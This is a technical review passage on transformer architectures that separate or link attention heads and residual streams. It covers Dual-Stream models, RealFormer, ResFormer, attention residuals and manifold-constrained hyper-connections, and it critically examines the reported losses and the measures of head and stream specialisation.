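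Kerce and Fox (2026) include an ordinary baseline in a companion paper from the same month, *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*. They trained four models on TinyStories, each with 6 layers, 6 heads and 384 coordinates.

| Streams | Attention | Feed-forward networks | Parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Dense | Dense | 22.2 million | 1.8114 |
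| Two, token stream frozen | Dense | Dense | 21.2 million | 1.8399 |
| Two, token stream frozen | Block-diagonal | Dense | 18.5 million | 1.9063 |
| Two, token stream frozen | Block-diagonal | Block-diagonal | 13.4 million | 2.1019 |

The loss is 5% higher than the ordinary Transformer's with separated attention and 16% higher with everything separated. Separating the feed-forward networks is again the step that raises the loss the most and removes the most parameters.

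The meaning of "block-diagonal attention" is less clear in these models. The paper says all the models with a frozen stream use the identity for the value and output matrices, yet it also describes one of them as having dense attention. Separating the attention removes 2.7 million parameters, but value and output matrices of this width have only about 1.8 million in total. The queries and keys may therefore have been block-diagonal too, which would make the separation stricter than in the main Dual-Stream models.

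The companion paper also tests whether separated heads have separate functions. One set of prompts has two versions, such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it" and the same text with the nouns swapped. A good model should link "it" to the key in both. Kerce and Fox switched off the heads whose attention depended most on word order, then measured how much more attention the model gave the right noun than the wrong one. The change in this difference, divided by the standard deviation (Cohen's d), was −0.16 with separated attention, −0.30 in the ordinary Transformer and −0.67 with everything separated.

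Separate channels can keep the heads' content apart without giving each head a distinct function, since the model with the strictest separation had the most entangled functions. The small effect in the model with separated attention is less impressive than it looks, because that model barely preferred the correct noun to begin with. Its preference fell from 0.0058 to 0.0008, a loss of 86%, while the fully separated model's fell from 0.0201 to 0.0068, a loss of 66%.

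Separating attention also did not produce a head that was clearly better at matching pronouns to nouns. On a set of 29 pronouns, the best head in the model with separated attention attended most to the right noun 48.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the best head in the ordinary Transformer. Unlike the ordinary Transformer's best heads, those of the separated model were concentrated in layers 3 and 4, which makes them easier to find.

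### What a low cost can show

All these models are small. The main paper gives the size as both 23 and 29 million parameters. The lower figure fits a dense model with 516 coordinates and a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. The higher one appears alongside settings of 8 heads and 512 coordinates. Kerce and Fox acknowledge that training on school material probably makes clear structure easier to learn, and that separation may hurt performance more in models with billions of parameters.

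Even if fixed blocks continued to raise the loss only slightly, it wouldn't follow that ordinary models keep their heads in separate channels. The increase could be small because the model would have satisfied the constraint anyway, or because many different arrangements work about equally well. The second explanation seems more likely, because the independent-rotations model that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained scrambled the blocks between layers with almost no increase in loss. If neither fixing the blocks nor scrambling them raises the loss much, we can't use the loss to infer which arrangement an unconstrained model learns.

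The dense baselines could provide more direct evidence. With six heads, the diagonal share of the output projection should be 16.7% by chance. Kerce and Fox did not report this share, but they could easily calculate it for the models they already trained.

### Modular heads without lanes

Kerce's later experiments mostly drop the fixed blocks. *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026) keeps the frozen token stream but uses a dense output projection and ordinary layer normalisation, so any head can write to any coordinate. It also adds a training objective that makes every layer, not just the last, predict the next token. A control model has the same architecture but is trained without this objective.

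Switching off two heads in the last layer reduced performance on eight capitalisation prompts by 11.4% in the supervised model and 2.1% in the control, although a figure in the paper gives 2.7% and 0.7% for what seems to be the same test. On 50 pronoun puzzles that require general knowledge, the average probability of the right answer rose by 1.15 percentage points in the supervised model and 0.05 in the control. Kerce describes this as an effect 23 times larger, but both confidence intervals include zero.

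The variation between puzzles is better evidence. Its standard deviation was 6.32 points in the supervised model and 0.63 in the control, and the two heads mattered a lot for some puzzles in the supervised model but for almost none in the control. This difference must come from the training objective, since both models had two streams and neither had a fixed block for each head. A head can therefore become more important for particular tasks without its own block.

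*Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers* (Kerce, 2026) also varies the streams and the per-layer objective, but not the blocks. It measures the geometry of the intermediate vectors, which affects how precisely an experimenter can steer a model by adding vectors to the stream.

### Identity matrices for values and output

He and Hofmann (2023), in *Simplifying Transformer Blocks*, removed the value and output matrices from a larger, 18-layer model by fixing both to the identity. This cut its parameters by 13%, from 167 million to 146 million. Two 768-by-768 matrices per layer would account for the reduction, so the stream is probably 768 dimensions wide, as in GPT-2 small.

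Each head then averages its own slice of the input vectors over the tokens it attends to and writes the result back to the same coordinates, so the attention layer moves no content between blocks. But the queries and keys are still computed from the whole vector, and the feed-forward networks mix all the coordinates. Because the model has only one stream, the heads in the next layer copy from this mixture. The blocks therefore stay separate for only a single attention step, while in the Dual-Stream Transformer with block-diagonal attention they stay separate throughout the model.

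He and Hofmann report that removing the matrices hardly slowed learning per training step. In their design, the model trained faster with the matrices fixed to the identity than with learned ones, and they can't fully explain why.

Part of the explanation may be that their attention layers have no residual connection, so the attention output replaces the old vector instead of being added to it. In GPT-2, that addition makes the layers share the same axes. Without it, the axes can change at every attention layer. Earlier components can then write directly in the axes that the value matrix would have produced, which makes that matrix unnecessary if it is invertible and normalisation doesn't interfere. The same change of axes can't also absorb the output projection, so fixing both matrices still restricts the model, but less than it would in GPT-2.

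He and Hofmann also trained a version whose matrices could move away from the identity. Each matrix was a weighted sum of a fixed part and a learned part, and the model learned both weights. In the vast majority of layers, the learned part's relative weight fell towards zero, leaving the matrix close to the identity.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing separate channels emerge in training, but its setup favours them. Because the fixed part is the identity, head 3 is connected to the third block from the start, so the symmetry argument doesn't apply to this model. A version whose fixed part sent each head's slice to a block with a different number would show whether training moves each head toward the block with its own number or keeps the starting arrangement.

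## Architectures that connect matching heads or blocks across layers

He and Hofmann's fixed identity matrices gave each head's number a meaning before training. Several other architectures carry numbering from one layer to the next by linking blocks of coordinates, heads with the same number, or whole parallel copies of the residual stream. In most of them, reordering the parts of a single layer changes the model's output, so the symmetry argument applies only to reorderings of the whole model.

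### Blocks that choose which layers to read

In an ordinary model, every layer reads the sum of all earlier outputs, each with weight one. Attention residuals, which the Kimi Team introduced in 2026, replace the sum with a weighted average. The model stores the token embedding and the output of every attention layer and feed-forward network separately. Before each new component, it scores the stored vectors against a query and applies softmax to get the weights. This is ordinary attention applied to layers instead of tokens, except that, as *Depth Memory* (2026) explains, the query is a learned parameter of the layer and does not depend on the token.

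All coordinates share these weights. Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, instead divide the coordinates into H equal blocks and let each block choose its own weights:

x_h = Σ_i α_ih s_ih

α_ih = exp(q_h · k_ih) / Σ_j exp(q_h · k_jh)

Here s_ih is the h-th block of the i-th stored vector, k_ih is the same block after RMSNorm, q_h is the block's learned query, and x_h is the h-th block of the next component's input. Setting H = 1 gives the original method. The H short queries together contain as many numbers as the original single query, so the change adds no parameters.

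Suppose the stored vectors are (1, 2 | 3, 4) and (5, 6 | 7, 8). With shared weights of 0.5 each, the next component receives (3, 4 | 5, 6). If the first block instead has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the second has weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the component receives (1.4, 2.4 | 6.2, 7.2).

The read is block-diagonal because each block of the result contains only numbers from the same block of the stored vectors. As in an ordinary model, RMSNorm still connects the blocks through the magnitude of the whole vector.

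The architecture fixes which coordinates form a block, and they are the same ones in every layer. Training determines which layers each block reads. The blocks don't belong to attention heads, and every head and feed-forward network reads and writes all of them, so content can cross between blocks at every component. But the design does remove a symmetry, because a rotation that mixes blocks would change the output. One can still rotate the stream inside a block, or swap two blocks throughout the model, without changing the output.

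### Gains from separate choices

Luo and colleagues trained models of three sizes on filtered text with a lot of science and code. The table gives validation losses.

| Parameters | Ordinary | One shared choice | 8 blocks | 16 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.031 | 2.970 | 2.969 | 2.996 |
| 350 million | 2.997 | 2.876 | 2.848 | 2.895 |
| 1 billion | 2.894 | 2.759 | 2.754 | 2.825 |

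Most of the improvement comes from choosing layers at all. Separate choices for eight blocks lower the loss by a further 0.001 to 0.028.

The advantage was much larger on ordinary web text. With the best learning rate for each method, eight blocks beat the shared choice by 0.010, 0.118 and 0.168 at the three sizes, and the shared choice did worse than an ordinary Transformer at the two larger ones. But the web models started from random queries, while the models in the table started from queries of zero, which weight all layers equally. In a test at a lower learning rate, the billion-parameter shared model trailed the ordinary Transformer by 0.082 when it started from random queries and by 0.018 when it started from zero. Much of the apparent benefit of separate blocks on web text may therefore come from making the model less sensitive to poor starting queries.

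Sixteen blocks did worse than one shared choice at all three sizes in the table. Luo and colleagues suggest that blocks this narrow split up content that a group of heads uses together. Since every head reads all the blocks, a simpler explanation is that features span blocks. In the small example, the second stored vector points along (5, 6, 7, 8) but contributes (0.5, 0.6, 5.6, 6.4), which points in a different direction. A head that reads along the original direction gets a distorted signal, and more blocks allow more distortion.

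They also tried matching the choices to heads. Their models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, so they let each group choose its own mixture of earlier layers. The loss differed from the block version's by at most 0.016, which is less than the error of about 0.07 that a single evaluation can have. With one run per size, they could have missed a small benefit, but there is no evidence that the blocks help because they correspond to heads.

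### Would the blocks differ without the design?

Luo and colleagues tested whether blocks that share one set of layer weights would weight the layers differently if each block had its own set. They cut the trained queries of models with shared weights into four slices and computed the weights that each slice produces alone. They then measured how far these were from the shared weights using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. For comparison, they repeated this with random queries of the same length.

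| Parameters | Width | Trained query | Random query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 512 | 0.273 | 0.038 |
| 124 million | 768 | 0.311 | 0.030 |
| 350 million | 1,024 | 0.570 | 0.058 |
| 1 billion | 1,280 | 0.701 | 0.095 |

The two smallest models have the same number of layers, so the difference between them comes from width. Luo and colleagues conclude that training makes the slices differ in which layers they read, and more so in wider models.

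However, the measure also reflects the size of the scores, not just disagreement between slices. The shared score of a stored vector is the sum of its four slice scores, so a single slice usually has smaller scores and flatter weights. Suppose there are two stored vectors and the first has a shared score 4 higher than the second, giving shared weights of 0.98 and 0.02. If all four slices agree perfectly, each contributes a difference of 1, and its own weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The divergence is then 0.51 despite the perfect agreement. Random queries don't correct for this, because they usually produce smaller score differences than trained ones. Multiplying each slice's scores by four before applying softmax would give a fairer measure.

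Slices of interleaved coordinates gave the same results as slices of adjacent ones, as the symmetry between coordinates predicts for a model with a shared choice.

Blocks that can weight layers separately learn to weight them differently. In the first ten reads of the billion-parameter model, a block's weight on a layer differed from the average over blocks by up to 0.28, compared with 0.067 for random queries. The pattern was similar on different text (correlation 0.77). However, there is little evidence that the blocks correspond to divisions an ordinary model already has.

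### Attention scores passed to the next layer

An older design links attention heads directly. He, Ravula and colleagues (2020), in *RealFormer*, add each head's attention scores to those of the head with the same number in the next layer, before softmax:

weights of head i = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + Prev_i)

Q and K contain the head's queries and keys, d is the length of each query and key, and Prev_i contains the scores from head i of the previous layer. The new total then goes to head i of the next layer.

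These scores bypass the residual stream, so head 3 of each layer, for example, has a private connection to head 3 of the next. The connection can influence where the later head attends, but it carries none of the content that the earlier head copied. The architecture fixes which heads are paired, and training determines the scores each head adds.

The design slightly improved BERT's accuracy at filling in hidden words, from 70.20% to 70.42% in the base model and from 73.72% to 74.76% in the largest.

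He and colleagues also tested whether matching heads became more alike by comparing the attention weights of same-numbered heads in adjacent layers on 8,192 texts. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure that is 0 for identical distributions, and found that it was significantly lower than in ordinary BERT, especially in the middle layers.

Some of this similarity follows from the addition. If a head receives scores of 2 and 0 for two tokens and adds nothing, it keeps the previous head's weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If its own scores are 0 and 1, its weights are 0.73 and 0.27, whereas without the link they would be 0.27 and 0.73. To reverse the previous head's preference, its own scores must differ by more than 2 in the opposite direction.

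Ordinary BERT is also an unfair baseline for comparing same-numbered heads, because similar heads in different layers often have different numbers, as *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models* found in large language models. Comparing RealFormer's same-numbered heads with BERT's best-matching heads would show whether RealFormer's link between layers makes heads more alike or mainly gives similar heads the same number.

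### Values shared with the first layer

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Value Residual Learning*, link what heads copy instead of where they attend. Their model, ResFormer, replaces the values in layer n with

V_n = a_n V_1 + b_n H W_n

where V_1 contains the first layer's values, H is the input to layer n, W_n is the layer's own value matrix, and a_n and b_n are single numbers that are either fixed or learned. V_1 and V_n list the values of all heads side by side, so adding them entry by entry sends the values of head 3 in the first layer to head 3 in later layers. The paper doesn't discuss this pairing.

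ResFormer links the individual entries of matching heads, as well as the heads themselves. For example, it adds entry 10 of head 3 in layer 1 to entry 10 of head 3 in layer 7, so the two layers have to use the same axes, whereas the axes within an ordinary head are arbitrary.

However, V_1 is computed from the token embeddings before any attention, so the first-layer head passes on no information from other tokens. The linked heads share its value projection of the embedding.

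In a model with 8 layers and 82 million parameters, adding V_1 to each layer's own values with equal fixed weights reduced the loss from 2.739 to 2.712. A version that added five times V_1 in only the last three layers reached 2.687. Another version, in which the last three layers used V_1 alone and had no value matrices of their own, still reached 2.696. Links from the second layer's values had almost no effect.

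Sharing other parts of the first layer in the same way made the model slightly worse, with a loss of 2.742 for queries, 2.746 for keys and 2.757 for attention weights. The attention-weight result seems to conflict with RealFormer, but RealFormer passes on scores before softmax and takes them from the previous layer, not the first.

Zhou and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each layer's values and those of the first layer, V_1. It was low in an ordinary Transformer and high in ResFormer after the addition. Both results are expected, because nothing makes an ordinary model use the same heads or axes in both layers, while ResFormer adds V_1 directly. The similarity before the addition is more informative. It was lower in the layers that relied most on V_1 than in other layers. A later head therefore seems to compute mainly what the values of the same-numbered first-layer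 head lack.

ResFormer pairs each later head with a fixed head in the first layer, but which heads are paired probably doesn't matter. If the link sent head 3's first-layer values to head 4 in every later layer, renumbering the later heads would recover ResFormer exactly. With the usual random starting weights, both versions should do equally well on average.

*SATFormer* (Gunasekaran, Wright and Zhu, 2026) adds a context-dependent gate to the link to control how much of V_1 enters. It reports that access to V_1 is sparse and varies with head and depth. The gated model had a lower loss than one with ungated links at all four sizes tested, from 130 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

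*Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) replaces the values in deep layers with vectors that each layer looks up by token. These vectors supply information about the token without linking to a first-layer head. If such a model matched ResFormer under the same training conditions, ResFormer's benefit would come from the token information and not from sharing it between heads.

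### Several residual streams side by side

Hyper-connections give a model several residual streams, each as wide as the original. Before each attention layer or feed-forward network F, the model combines the streams into one input vector. It then adds the component's output to each stream with a separate weight, and can mix the streams with one another:

X_new = M X + wᵀ F(r X)

X has one row per stream. The row vector r contains the reading weights, w contains the writing weights, and M is the mixing matrix. The model learns all three, and they can vary between tokens.

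For example, take two streams containing (1, 2) and (5, 6). Reading weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give the component the input (2, 3). Suppose it outputs (4, 0) and the writing weights are 1 and 0.5. If M keeps 90% of each stream and adds 10% of the other, the first stream becomes (1.4, 2.4) + (4, 0) = (5.4, 2.4), and the second becomes (4.6, 5.6) + (2, 0) = (6.6, 5.6).

Like the Kronecker matrices in the Dual-Stream Transformer, M can move coordinate 200 of one stream only to coordinate 200 of another. But no stream is reserved for a particular head, since all the heads in a layer receive the same combined input.

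*xHC* (2026) explains that unrestricted mixing can amplify or weaken signals as they pass through many layers. If each of 86 steps enlarged a signal by 10%, it would grow about 3,600-fold. To prevent this, *mHC* (2025) introduced manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which require the entries of M to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. Each mixing step is then a weighted average of reorderings of the streams, and so is the product of many steps.

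The restriction doesn't keep the streams separate. With the example matrix, each step shrinks the difference between the two streams to 80% of its previous size, so 11% would remain after ten steps. Without new writes to make them differ, the streams stay distinct only if M stays very close to the identity.

If M is the identity, the streams are different weighted sums of the same layer outputs. Suppose layer 3 writes with weights (1, 0), layer 4 writes with (0, 1), and layer 10 reads with (0.9, 0.1). Layer 10 then receives 90% of layer 3's output and 10% of layer 4's. A layer can thus draw more on some earlier layers than on others, much as it can with attention residuals, but less flexibly. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) combines the two methods in a model with 10 billion parameters and four streams.

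### Streams in small trained models

The first studies suggested that models make limited use of the extra streams. Alimaskina and colleagues found that one stream dominated in models with 120 and 360 million parameters. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) found that the mixing matrices in three constrained designs ended up close to the identity matrix. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) used the method to adapt trained models and found that some layers mixed all the streams, while others mixed almost none.

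Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, tested what the streams do in a constrained model with four streams and 781 million parameters. They set two streams to zero, restored one of them, and measured how much of the change in the predictions disappeared. With streams 0 and 2 set to zero, restoring stream 0 removed 81% of the change and restoring stream 2 removed 75%, which they interpret as redundancy.

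However, other pairs are just as evenly matched, such as streams 2 and 3, at 73% and 72%. Stream 1 recovered less than its partner in every pair, between 58% and 67%, so the clearest result is that it matters least. Some of the damage may also come from using zeros instead of average values, as it did with massive activations.

An informal experiment compared an ordinary model, an mHC model and a variant called mHC-lite, which builds its mixing matrices directly from permutations. The mHC and mHC-lite models each had four streams and 781 million parameters. The experimenter used the logit lens, applying the model's output matrix to one stream at a time to see what that stream would predict.

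At the last layer, the mHC streams mostly predicted the same word, "floor", while the mHC-lite streams predicted different words, including "sofa", "floor" and "end". The write-up is inconsistent about whether one of the mHC streams predicted a different word, and the experimenter has no explanation for the difference between the two designs. It's also unclear how much a single stream's prediction means, because the model normally predicts from a combination of its streams.

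The mHC model reached 90% of its final accuracy by layer 22, the ordinary model by layer 31, and mHC-lite by layer 35. All three ended at about 38.2% accuracy. Previous-token and induction heads also appeared earlier in the models with several streams. The experimenter identified heads by removing them and tracing the effects, not by examining their OV matrices, and warns that the appearance of several roles in one head could be noise.

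### Streams in a large model

*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter language model with 43 layers and four constrained streams of 4,096 coordinates each.

The number of streams a component uses can be measured as 1 / Σp², where p₁ to p₄ are its weights on the four streams, converted to fractions. Equal use of all four streams gives 4, while fractions of 0.7 and 0.3 on two streams give 1.7. By this measure, components read from an average of 2.0 streams and wrote to an average of 1.8.

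No stream dominated across all layers. Streams 0 and 1 had the largest reading weight at 32 of the 44 components in layers 0 to 21, and streams 2 and 3 had it at 36 of the 42 components in layers 22 to 42. The streams started out identical, but their cosine similarity averaged only 0.40 from layer 1 onwards.

The streams mixed mostly in the first half of the network. Their figures imply that a stream takes on average about 9% of its content from the others at each component in layers 0 to 21, and about 2% at each component after that. Even at the lower rate, a stream that keeps 98.2% of its content at each of 42 steps ends with less than half of its original content.

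To test whether the exchange matters, Zhao and colleagues replaced the trained model's mixing matrices with the identity matrix. In layers 22 to 42, this raised perplexity by only 1.9% and left the average score on six tests almost unchanged. In layers 0 to 21, it raised perplexity by 41%, so the exchange matters there. Adapting the early exchange to the text matters little, since replacing each early matrix with its average over many texts raised perplexity by only 0.2%.

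The second half of this model can therefore use four separate, numbered lanes, each spanning 21 layers. But each lane carries a different mixture of layer outputs, and every head can read from all four.

The preference for the identity may also come from how training starts. Any other fixed reordering of the streams would keep them just as separate, since renumbering the streams at each layer would turn it into the identity. Four streams have 24 possible orders, so training with no initial preference would produce the identity only about one time in 24. Zhao and colleagues note that one can't tell from the finished model whether mixing wasn't useful in the late layers or the training method made it hard to learn.

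Some newer designs build in distinctions between streams that mHC leaves to training. According to Zhao and colleagues, Tencent's Hy4-preview uses four streams with identity mixing, so stream 2 in one layer continues as stream 2 in the next. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) instead trains different streams on different objectives. Each stream's number therefore identifies its objective before training begins, and swapping two streams throughout the model would also require swapping their objectives.
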